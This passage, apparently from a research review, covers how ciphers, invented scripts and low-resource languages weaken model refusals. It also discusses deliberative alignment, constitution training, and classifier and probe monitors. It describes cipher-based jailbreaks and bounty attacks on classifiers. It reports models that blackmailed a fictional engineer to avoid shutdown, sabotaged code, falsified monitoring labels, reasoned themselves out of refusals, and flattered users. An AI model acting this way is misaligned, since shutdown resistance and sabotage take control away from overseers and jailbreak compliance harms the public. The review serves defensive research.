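The results vary more among models that learned from the prompt. With only harmless examples, Gemini went from 1% to 11%, a quarter of its increase in the main experiment, so most of that increase depends on the harmful examples. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 0% to 28%, more than twice its rate with harmful examples included. Perhaps the harmful examples made Claude more likely to refuse. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini only on data that included harmful examples, so nobody can tell how much of its 74.3% would remain without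 them.

The gap could also have arisen because the fine-tuned models had to write out each exam question in English before answering it, but did not have to do this for the harmful requests. When Li and colleagues dropped this step for the exam questions, Llama3-8B, trained on harmless data, still gave harmful answers to 41.3% of requests in the new writing, compared with 2.0% in English.

### Missing transfer or a learned habit

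The benign-only result has two possible explanations. One is mismatched generalisation, meaning the model learned to refuse in English but this did not carry over to the cipher. The other is that fine-tuning taught the model to answer anything written in the cipher, because every cipher example was a harmless question followed by an answer.

Training on harmless data can remove a model's refusals. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmless instructions so that Llama-3.1-8B refused about a third of them, then trained it on the rewritten instructions paired with the ordinary helpful answers. The average harmfulness of its answers to harmful requests rose to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 after training on the original instructions.

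Wang and colleagues also inserted four alarming words into each harmless instruction. When the words were scattered through the text, the trained model failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests. When the same words were in a block at the end, it failed to refuse only 5%. Before training, the model had refused the harmless instructions about equally often in both cases. They conclude that the model had learned to disregard a block in a predictable place and still refused harmful requests elsewhere. They did not study ciphers, but an unusual form of writing is just as easy to recognise. A model could learn to answer anything written in that form while still refusing in English, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found.

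Harmless training in real languages can also make models more or less safe. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared training in English with training in other languages. In two thirds of cases, harmful compliance rose more in models tested in the language of their training than in the English baseline. Some Qwen models became more cautious instead, and the changes in safety did not follow changes in ability.

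Li and colleagues added examples of refusals to Llama3-8B's training. Refusals in English barely reduced the rate of harmful answers in the new writing, from 40.3% to 38.3%. The same refusals in the new writing reduced it to 8.3%, with little effect on exam scores. The model had therefore not simply forgotten how to refuse. But the experiment doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because refusals in the new writing would both supply the missing safety training and break a habit of always answering.

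The model's activations give some support to the missing-transfer explanation. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them to tell harmful English requests from harmless ones. In the middle layers, the classifier reached an AUC of about 0.99 on English and about 0.80 on the new writing (0.5 is chance). In the early layers, it did no better than chance on the new writing.

They then replaced some of the model's activations on each harmful request in the new writing with those from the English version. This reduced harmful answers from 52% to 2% in the model trained only on harmless data. So the weak internal signal of harm is part of the cause, though fine-tuning may have weakened that signal as well as failing to build it.

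### Where the gap closes

The gap closes when the model can no longer read the input. Li and colleagues randomly corrupted the new writing in both Llama3-8B's training and its tests. As the deletion rate rose from 5% to 40%, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 1.3% and harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 0.7%. Replacing characters had a similar effect.

When extra characters were inserted at the highest rate, however, the model scored below 1% on all three exams but still gave harmful answers to 36.0% of the requests. At a slightly lower insertion rate, human readers found that 44% of the replies to harmful requests were at least partly relevant, compared with 40% of the replies to the matching harmless requests. A model can get the gist of a request from text that is too damaged for it to do mathematics, so low exam scores do not guarantee that it cannot help with harm. Gemma's results in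 Amharic supported the same conclusion about refusals.

Models that haven't been taught an unfamiliar form of writing often reply off topic instead. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) tested ten open models on harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, and on the same requests rewritten in other characters. The models refused 93.2% of the Arabic requests but only 25.4% of those in Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters. Off-topic text replaced most of the missing refusals and made up 64.2% of the replies to Arabizi. Across all six forms of writing, only 1.0% of replies contained specific, usable harmful content.

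Yet the models could often recover the meaning when asked to. Qwen3-4B picked the correct meaning of an Arabizi request from four similar options 78.5% of the time, but refused only 5% of those requests. Li and colleagues probably found so much more harm than Bin Safi because they had given their models a fluency that Bin Safi's mostly lacked. The largest model, Gemma-3-27B, produced specific harmful content in Arabizi most often, at a rate of 4.0%. That is still low, but the models most at risk are the ones that can read a new form of writing without help.

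The gap between understanding and safety persists in a larger model. Llama3-70B gave 2% harmful answers in English and 63% in the new writing, while its exam scores barely changed. Llama3-8B showed similar results with two other invented ways of writing.

Some newer systems produce almost no harmful answers in the cipher because they reject the form of the writing. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with 1% of the harmful requests and refused 70% in ordinary English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty replies to the ciphered prompts, which Li and colleagues attribute to filters Anthropic added since Claude 4 Sonnet.

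A rejection of this kind is weak evidence that the model recognises harm. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful and harmless requests in look-alike characters and added an announcement that the text was encoded. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of each, though in English it had refused 92% of the harmful requests and only 10% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful encoded requests but only 30% of the harmless ones. A test with harmful requests alone would have rated the two models almost equally safe. For two of the four models tested, it was mainly the announcement, not the characters, that made them worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

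### Flattery and stereotypes

Li and colleagues also tested two behaviours unrelated to harmful requests. The first was sycophancy, measured as how often a model sides with the user's stated view against the reference answer. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 52.0% in English and 68.7% in the new writing, and GPT-4.1 mini's was 56.0% and 70.3%.

The second was stereotyping. A typical question mentions a janitor and a professor and asks which of them did better at school. It gives no information that could settle this, so the right answer is that one cannot tell. Gemini chose the stereotyped answer in 2.0% of cases in English and 15.7% in the new writing. GPT-4.1 mini did so in 7.3% and 28.7%, respectively.

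These results matter for the wider problem because developers mostly want behaviours other than refusal from a model. They are weaker evidence than the benign-only runs, because both models had again learned from data with 10% harmful examples. A model that misreads a question may also guess, and guessing among three options would produce the stereotyped answer a third of the time. Comparing stereotyped errors with errors in the opposite direction would help separate bias from confusion.

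### Decoding before answering

If a model refuses harmful requests in English and can translate the input into English, an obvious remedy is to have it translate before responding. Li and colleagues tested this as a control, requiring models trained only on harmless data to write out every request in English first. Harmful answers fell from 40.3% to 14.3% in Llama3-8B and from 49.3% to 20.7% in Gemma-7B, which closed about 70% of the gap to the English rate for Llama and about 90% for Gemma. The step brings back the refusals learned in English, which is what a developer wants, but Li and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because those experiments would then no longer test whether safety had carried over.

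Bin Safi tried the remedy on five models that had received no extra training. Each model first rewrote the request in its usual script, then received the result as a new request. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. In the best case, Gemma-3-4B on Hindi written in Latin letters by a fixed scheme, the refusal rate rose from 34% to 86% when the model decoded the requests first, compared with 100% for requests in the original Hindi script. Gains on Arabizi were much smaller because it has no standard spelling and the models decoded it less accurately.

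Decoding errors were usually harmless in these tests. When a model misread a dangerous word as an innocent one, it answered the innocent request, and at most 2% of the replies contained specific harmful content. But the user gets an answer to a question they didn't ask, which is a poor result if the original request was legitimate. Someone seeking harmful help could also write the request so that the decoding step fails but the model still understands the general meaning later.

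Decoding may improve ordinary answers too. In *All Code, No Thought* (October 2025), Guo, Sleight and Roger found that models reason poorly in ciphered text even when they can translate it.

The system also has to determine when to decode. Models often recognise a familiar cipher without being told. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, April 2026) describes sending four chatbots a greeting in a well-known letter-shifting cipher. Three decoded it and replied, but the fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, did neither because its safety filter paused the chat.

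A filter that reacts to how text looks will often raise false alarms. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that Base64 text, hexadecimal sequences and the identifiers programmers use for versions of their code can trigger a block. Programmers often paste such strings into chats. If a detector sent suspicious text to be decoded instead of blocking it, a false alarm would cause a short delay rather than end the conversation.

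An invented form of writing is harder to handle, since a detector may notice that the text is odd but have no rule for decoding it. The model that learned the writing may be the only system that can decode it. The simplest policy is to have the model restate every request in plain language before it answers. This needs no detector, and for ordinary English the restatement is nearly a copy. However, it adds text and time to every request, and it is only as reliable as the model's reading of the request.

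For Twi, the restatement would be a translation that the developer's raters cannot check, and for a long program it would be a summary that might leave things out. Even an accurate restatement only puts the request in a familiar form, and the model's response then depends on how it learned to judge such requests. A model trained to reason over written rules could apply them to the restated text.

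## Teaching the model written principles: deliberative alignment and constitutions

A written rule can be about what a text means. "Do not help anyone steal a car" covers a request in English, Twi or cipher, because the request has the same meaning in each. Preference data contain no explicit rule, only thousands of English examples that fit this rule and a narrower one about English requests equally well. A developer who can't collect ratings for every form of writing might therefore teach the model the rule itself.

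Write m(x) for the meaning of a request x, and R for a rule that depends only on meaning. If a transformation T preserves meaning, then

m(T(x)) = m(x), and so R(m(T(x))) = R(m(x))

A written rule applies to an encoded request just as it does to the original, but the model can still misapply it. The model must read the request correctly, recall the relevant rule and then act on it. If it managed each step 95% of the time, given success at the earlier steps, it would get only about 86% of requests right (0.95³). Some rules also depend on wording as well as meaning. Whether a joke about an ethnic group is insulting can depend on a single word, which translation replaces.

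### Rules that shape the labels

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's original method, uses principles to produce training data. The model criticises and revises its answers to prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, and is trained to give the revised answers. An AI judge's choices then replace human ratings.

The method needs a model that speaks the language of the prompt, but no rater who does. Bevan (2024), in *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, tried a version of it in eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino. The 7,000 prompts came with labels for the type of harm. Bevan inserted these labels into Anthropic's instructions for criticism and revision, and machine-translated the instructions into the language of each prompt. A 12-billion-parameter model with its refusals disabled wrote the original answers and the revisions. Bevan marked each revision as better than the original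 in the preference data, so this version didn't need a judge to compare them.

A model trained on a mixture with 15% safety data gave harmful answers to 14% of new prompts, compared with 31% for a model trained without safety data. Harms specific to one culture fell more than those found everywhere. Adding the criticism step raised the rate of harmful answers to 25%. One likely reason is that more of the revisions in that version contained stray remarks, such as an announcement that a revised answer would follow. Bevan noticed the remarks in English but needed a fluent reader to confirm them in Hindi.

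The experiment shows that AI-made labels can work in a language without human ratings, but because all eight languages were in the training data, it doesn't show that a principle taught in one language carries over to another. GPT-4o graded the answers, and Bevan had not yet measured whether the safer model was still as helpful.

### Rules the model learns

In constitutional AI, the principles guide whoever writes or labels the training data, and the model learns from that data. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the model the rules directly. The method applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, beginning with o1.

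OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. For each safety-related prompt, it then puts the relevant policies from its written safety specification in the system prompt, and the model reasons about them before answering. Another model with access to the policies filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policies from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. The reasoning still refers to the deleted policies, so the model has to learn their content to reproduce that reasoning. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model with access to the policies to score its answers.

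The two methods differ in what reaches the trained model:

constitutional AI: prompt + principles → revised answer or preference label; the model trains on the prompt and that result

deliberative alignment: prompt + policies → reasoning that cites the policies, and an answer; the model trains on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer

Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment both use a judge with access to the rules. However, a model trained with constitutional AI has to infer the rules from the answers the judge preferred, while a model trained with deliberative alignment can recall them when it gets a new request.

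OpenAI also had a practical motive. In the paper's introduction, which *LLMs之o3* reprints with a Chinese translation, OpenAI argues that as models improve, fewer people are qualified to label their answers, which makes it harder for safety to keep up with ability. Deliberative alignment needs no human-written answers or reasoning and reserves human experts for evaluation. This removes raters from training on inputs they cannot read, but evaluation still needs someone who can read the answers.

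The judge has to be able to read the inputs too. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares a model that trains on its own judgements to the occultist Aleister Crowley, who wanted to stop saying "I" and cut himself with a razor each time he did. This worked because Crowley could tell when he had said it. A judge that misses the harm in a Twi request can't tell when the model has broken a rule, however clear the rule is, and may reward the model for helping.

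In OpenAI's main example, a user writes a request in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The user asks for an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site, so that the police can't find them, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the text letter by letter. It considers that running such a site may be legal, but decides that evading the police falls under the policy on facilitating wrongdoing, and refuses. Researchers who studied the artificial cipher had to instruct their models to decode a request before answering, whereas o1 does so here without being told to.

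In its reasoning, o1 also treats the encoding as a sign that the user is trying to trick it. The example doesn't show whether o1 would answer a harmless question in ROT13, which would be worth testing because some models refuse almost anything that looks encoded.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models while wrongly refusing fewer harmless requests, and that its safety training generalised strongly to scenarios outside the training data. The announcement doesn't give separate scores for encoded or non-English prompts, or state whether the safety data contained any. A high score on ciphered requests would be evidence of transfer only if the developer kept such requests out of both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning. Even then, success with an old and common code like ROT13 would be little evidence of success with Twi, a language that no program can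 decode exactly.

### Where the remaining failures come from

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) examined why models trained this way still fail. They used reasoning from larger models to train six small ones, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and then sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. On many prompts that a small model had at first answered unsafely, it gave safe answers more than half the time. Such a model has learned the policy well enough to follow it, but does so inconsistently.

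They then compared each answer with the model as it was before the safety training, which they call the base model. Let h_new and h_base be the activations of the two models at the last token of the same prompt and answer. The measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (h_new · h_base) / (|h_new| |h_base|)

Unsafe answers tended to have a higher similarity. Pathmanathan and Huang concluded that these answers come from behaviour the model retained from before training. Choosing the least similar of the eight answers reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the reduction was 22% to 48%. However, scores fell by about 8% in mathematics and 11% on a test of general knowledge. Choosing the answer the model was most certain of increased the success rate of attacks by 46% to 87%, so the model's confidence was a poor indicator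 of safety.

High similarity doesn't prove that the old behaviour caused the unsafe answer. An answer that reasons about policies will differ from anything the earlier model would have written, so the measure may partly detect the new style of reasoning. Still, the explanation fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, in which the old behaviour persists where the new training is weak. If so, the old behaviour should appear more often on ciphered text. This remains a prediction, because Pathmanathan and Huang's main results include no encoded or non-English prompts.

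Reasoning can also lead a model to break the rules. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that after training on harmless mathematics or code, reasoning models persuaded themselves not to refuse, for example by inventing innocent assumptions about the user to justify helping. A model could decode a request perfectly, recall the right policy and still find a reason not to follow it.

The chain of thought can also help a rater who can't read Twi, because the model can reason in English about a Twi request. That only helps if the written reasoning reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Astral Codex Ten describes a history teacher who graded pupils' reflections on their homework. Pupils who had copied from Wikipedia wrote that they had sought out original sources and come to appreciate the complexity of history. OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by selecting for good reasoning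 only during fine-tuning and not rewarding it during reinforcement learning. Current models also need the chain of thought to reach good answers, so it must play some part in producing them.

### The language of the reasoning

A model that reasons in the user's language may have trouble applying policies it has only reasoned about in English. Al Sahili's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, a five-week project in early 2026, tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that tended to reason in the language of the prompt. The training data were about 1,000 refusals with policy-based reasoning. Al Sahili translated either the requests alone or both the requests and the reasoning, and tested the model in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The table shows the average percentage of safe answers on two sets of harmful requests.

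| Safety training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| English only | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6 | 84.2 |

Most of the improvement over English-only training came from translating the requests, which accounted for 14.5 of the 16.6 points gained on StrongREJECT and 7.8 of the 8.8 on JBB. Al Sahili concludes that the reasoning should be translated too, and doing so did give the best averages. But the extra one or two points could easily be noise, since the results come from a single small model and were graded by an AI judge. The results for Hindi were also uneven.

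The English-only row matters more for languages without raters, because that training left out four of the five test languages. The average rose by 29 points on StrongREJECT. Part of that rise comes from English itself, and nobody measured how often the model refused harmless requests, so it is uncertain how much the training transferred to the other languages. Surprisingly, models trained on translated reasoning often did better in English than the model trained only in English. Al Sahili suggests that seeing the same argument in several languages keeps a model from tying it to English phrasing.

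Copying a reasoning model's verdicts without its reasoning can backfire. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three small open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, hoping to protect them from jailbreaks in other languages, but the models became less safe.

### Rules and the reasons behind them

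The writers of a list of rules cannot foresee every case. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Deliberative Alignment* gave the example of an AI running a machine whose manual sets a maximum pressure. In an emergency, an experienced operator may exceed the limit because engineers build in a margin. The manual doesn't mention this margin, and operators learn about it by word of mouth. An AI that knows only the manual has no good way to decide whether to exceed the limit. Mowshowitz worried that a model could know every rule and still not follow the rules as their writers intended. Human evaluators check the results after training, but he thought they catch roughly the problems that older methods already caught. They would catch fewer in answers they can't read.

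Developers disagree about how much to explain to the model. OpenAI's Model Spec leans towards clear rules, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude is meant to cultivate values and judgement that the model can apply in context. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the differences between the two documents to this choice, which they also tested by experiment. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model is trained on many synthetic documents about its specification.

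In a toy example of what these documents can do, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B learned from identical chats to prefer certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One had first been trained on documents explaining the preference by affordability, and the other on documents explaining it by attachment to American culture. Afterwards the first preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The chats were compatible with both values, and the documents determined which one each model learned. Training on English refusals is similarly compatible with two rules, refusing harmful requests in any language or refusing them only in English. Documents that state the reason for refusing might determine which rule the model learns.

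Li, Wichers and colleagues then wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added many detailed subrules, about as long in total as the reasons. Both additions improved behaviour when an AI agent discovered that it might be replaced and had a chance to do harm to prevent this. Reasons were more effective than subrules at stopping models from misusing their own policies to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

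The same method did better than a version of deliberative alignment that included OpenAI's fine-tuning stage but not its reinforcement learning. When trained on the documents and then on example conversations, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 5% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 7%. When trained on conversations with policy-based reasoning, they misbehaved in 48% and 14% of cases, respectively. With enough training examples, Qwen3-32B did about equally well with either method.

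Anthropic reached similar conclusions with its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started from the finding that Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They attributed this to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which left the model, when it worked as an agent with tools, to fall back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AIs, much of it from science fiction. Failures in cipher are usually explained in a similar way, except that the form of writing is new to the model rather than the situation.

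Training the model on about 10,000 demonstrations of good behaviour, in scenarios much like the test, reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the training data also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset of about 3 million tokens, in which users face a dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, worked as well. Most of that effect came from the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude was shown the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each answer. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

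Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that live up to it. The combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. Documents taught the constitution's content better than chats containing the same information. Anthropic thus now teaches the model the constitution's text as well as using it to judge answers. OpenAI once named teaching the model the text as the advantage of deliberative alignment over constitutional AI.

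Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in these scenarios when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character, and anything that moves the model away from that character could weaken it. A prompt in an invented script might have this effect, but nobody has tested it.

A model that scores very well on one kind of dilemma may still misbehave in others. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved on Anthropic's blackmail and sabotage tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

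### Whether the lesson survives further training

Kutasov and colleagues found that principles learned early lasted through the long reinforcement learning that followed. Models trained on the constitution documents stayed ahead of models that weren't throughout reinforcement learning, and the benefits of the two kinds of training added up.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported the opposite in March 2026. Researchers trained three copies of a model the size of o4-mini: one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, one on the same number about AIs that choose the wrong action, and one on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copy trained on good examples did best and the copy trained on bad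 examples did worst, as expected. In chats, those two copies behaved about equally well, and both matched or beat the third. In tests where the model acted as an agent, all three averaged about the same. More reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the choice of documents.

The studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. OpenAI's documents described AIs in fictional scenarios and explained their choices, while Anthropic's also set out the principles and character that Claude should have. Anthropic's reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which would reinforce the documents, and OpenAI's did not. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic saw effects from 14 million tokens of stories. A fair test would apply the same later training to models trained on each set of documents. The same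 doubt applies to newer methods. When Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce alignment failures in August 2026, it did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

If later training matters most, developers can teach the values at that stage. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields to test for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, and gave each conversation criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement-learning data. A baseline model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

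The trained model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. A version that was trained on these traits only in health conversations improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on code and of deception. The model was also harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile prompts or harmful fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning comparison, though, the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary training may explain some of the difference.

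### New situations and new forms of writing

A health conversation and a coding task cover different subjects, but an English-speaking rater with the right training can read both. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe the difference between their training and their tests in terms of field, task and grading, not language or encoding. The tests in *Teaching Claude Why*, *Model Spec Midtraining* and OpenAI's midtraining study also present unfamiliar situations in readable text. Only the ROT13 example and the three multilingual experiments involve text that a rater might not be able to read. Of these, Al Sahili's English-only run gives the clearest measure of transfer to languages left out of the safety training.

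Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations may not predict good behaviour in unfamiliar writing. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between pairs of tests. That is more than chance would produce, so the tests do have something in common, but a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another, even among tests that people can read and grade.

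Teaching a model the reasons behind its rules may also help less with unfamiliar forms of writing than with unfamiliar situations. An agent that finds a chance to blackmail someone may have no rule for the case, but it can work one out if it knows why its other rules exist. A ciphered request for a weapon falls under a rule the model already has, but the model may fail to connect the ciphered words with the rule, and explaining the rule better won't necessarily fix that.

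Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by taking two copies of a small open model, training one on constitution documents, and giving both the same safety training in English. They would then teach both copies an invented cipher using only harmless questions, and compare how often each helps with harmful and harmless requests written in the cipher. Any loss of caution from the cipher training would affect both copies, so a difference between them would come from the documents. Researchers could also ask each copy, in cipher, which principle applies to a request. This would show whether a copy that helps with a harmful request fails to recognize the relevant principle or recognizes it and helps anyway.

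## Monitors that read the input or the model's internal state

When a model fails to apply its rules to a ciphered request, a monitor can still block the answer. But the monitor must recognise harm in the same unfamiliar text, and its developers need labelled examples to train it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on such examples without anyone having to read them. A newer Anthropic tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes a model's activations in English, which might help a rater understand how the model interpreted an input the rater cannot read.

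### Labels that come before the disguise

A classifier is a model that labels text, here as harmful or harmless. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a constitution that lists permitted content, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for the entries on both lists. Programs translated these texts into other languages, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). The classifiers were trained on the results and on harmless text from contractors.

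Each text takes its label from the list entry behind it, before any program alters the wording. Write y(x) for the label of a text x, and T for a meaning-preserving transformation. Then

y(T(x)) = y(x)

When a program translates a forbidden request into Swahili, the result is a correctly labelled Swahili example, even if nobody at the company reads Swahili. People can check the English originals instead. Developers also label preference data before translating it, but harm labels are more likely to stay correct after a rough translation. A badly translated request for a weapon is still a request for a weapon, whereas one clumsy phrase can change which of two answers people prefer.

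Some translations will be bad enough to make the label wrong, and most of these errors will probably be harmless text labelled as harmful. This is because a bad translation often makes a harmful request harmless but rarely makes a harmless one harmful. A classifier trained on such data may learn to treat broken Swahili as a sign that a request is harmful. People who write Swahili informally would then get more wrongful refusals, and a developer who reads only English couldn't tell that the refusals were wrongful.

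Correct labels don't help with transformations that nobody thought to include in the training data. Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers on such gaps with 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods and transformations kept out of training. They kept only attempts that got a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so the model could work with the disguises in the test. Claude alone blocked 14% of the attempts, compared with more than 95% when classifiers were added. Larger classifiers and more kinds of transformation in the training data generally improved detection. In preliminary experiments, training the model itself to resist successful attacks carried over less well and did not reliably generalise, for instance from ordinary text to code.

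The result is encouraging, but researchers can only test transformations they know about. As with Claude's refusals in seven languages, a pooled rate can also hide a complete failure. If the classifiers missed every attempt in a form of writing that made up 4% of the total, the pooled rate could still be 96%. However, Sharma and colleagues found that no single transformation got answers to all ten of their test questions.

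The test also depended on a grader that could read the answers. One language model converted disguised answers into plain English, and another compared the converted text with a list of facts that a harmful answer would contain. If the conversion fails, a harmful answer can count as a successful defence.

### Hours of testing and wrongful refusals

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. They spent more than 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions, with a central estimate of 4,720. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

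The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, too much for any product. Sharma and colleagues then built a revised version with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. On 5,000 conversations from claude.ai, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that the increase was not statistically significant. Wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

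The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points therefore come from different systems, and the paid testers never tried to break the one with few refusals. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over the week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to break it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal.

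Ciphers and encodings were among the most successful ways to get past the output classifier, which reads only the model's answer. If the question sets up a code and the model replies in it, the answer may make no sense without the question. Sharma and colleagues had anticipated this and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. This rule depends on the form of a conversation, not its content, so it can also block someone who only wants to play with a cipher.

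The demonstration's automatic grader also had trouble reading some answers. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimated that extra decoding and a grader without safeguards would have changed 0.26% of all results.

### Judging the question and answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the question together with the answer as the model writes it. This makes a coded answer readable if the conversation contains the key. It helps less if the model learned the code in training, as the fine-tuned models did in the artificial-cipher experiments, because the conversation then doesn't include the key.

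Reading both sides cost 50% more computing. To save most of it, the researchers put a cheaper check in front and sent only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations of the model being guarded. At token t it computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a holds the activations from all layers at that token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is the logistic function. Each probability depends on very little new calculation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

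The probe has to score an answer before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer and a harmless one can open with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the score for that sentence towards 0.5. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful answer is barely penalised. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd token wouldn't cause the whole answer to be flagged.

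If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Their errors are more independent than those of two text classifiers, and together they worked better than either alone.

The table compares the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

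| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

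Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the added computation at about 1%.

The clearest gain is that the new system needs less computation. Anthropic also reports 87% fewer wrongful refusals, but this compares 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points measured for the 2025 version. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the reduction is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The evidence for greater robustness is thin. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time even with no improvement. Outside the bounty programme,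 expert testers using automated tools and considerable effort found universal jailbreaks for the system with two text classifiers.

Human testing hours have since become a less useful measure. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as all its bounty participants combined. It compared an automated system with bounties run against its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September. Such a system might try many more forms of writing than people would think of, but it would still need a grader that can read the answers.

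### What a probe can read

A probe uses the activations from which the model produces its answer, so unlike a small text filter, it doesn't have to read the input itself. Anthropic adds that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its internal representations.

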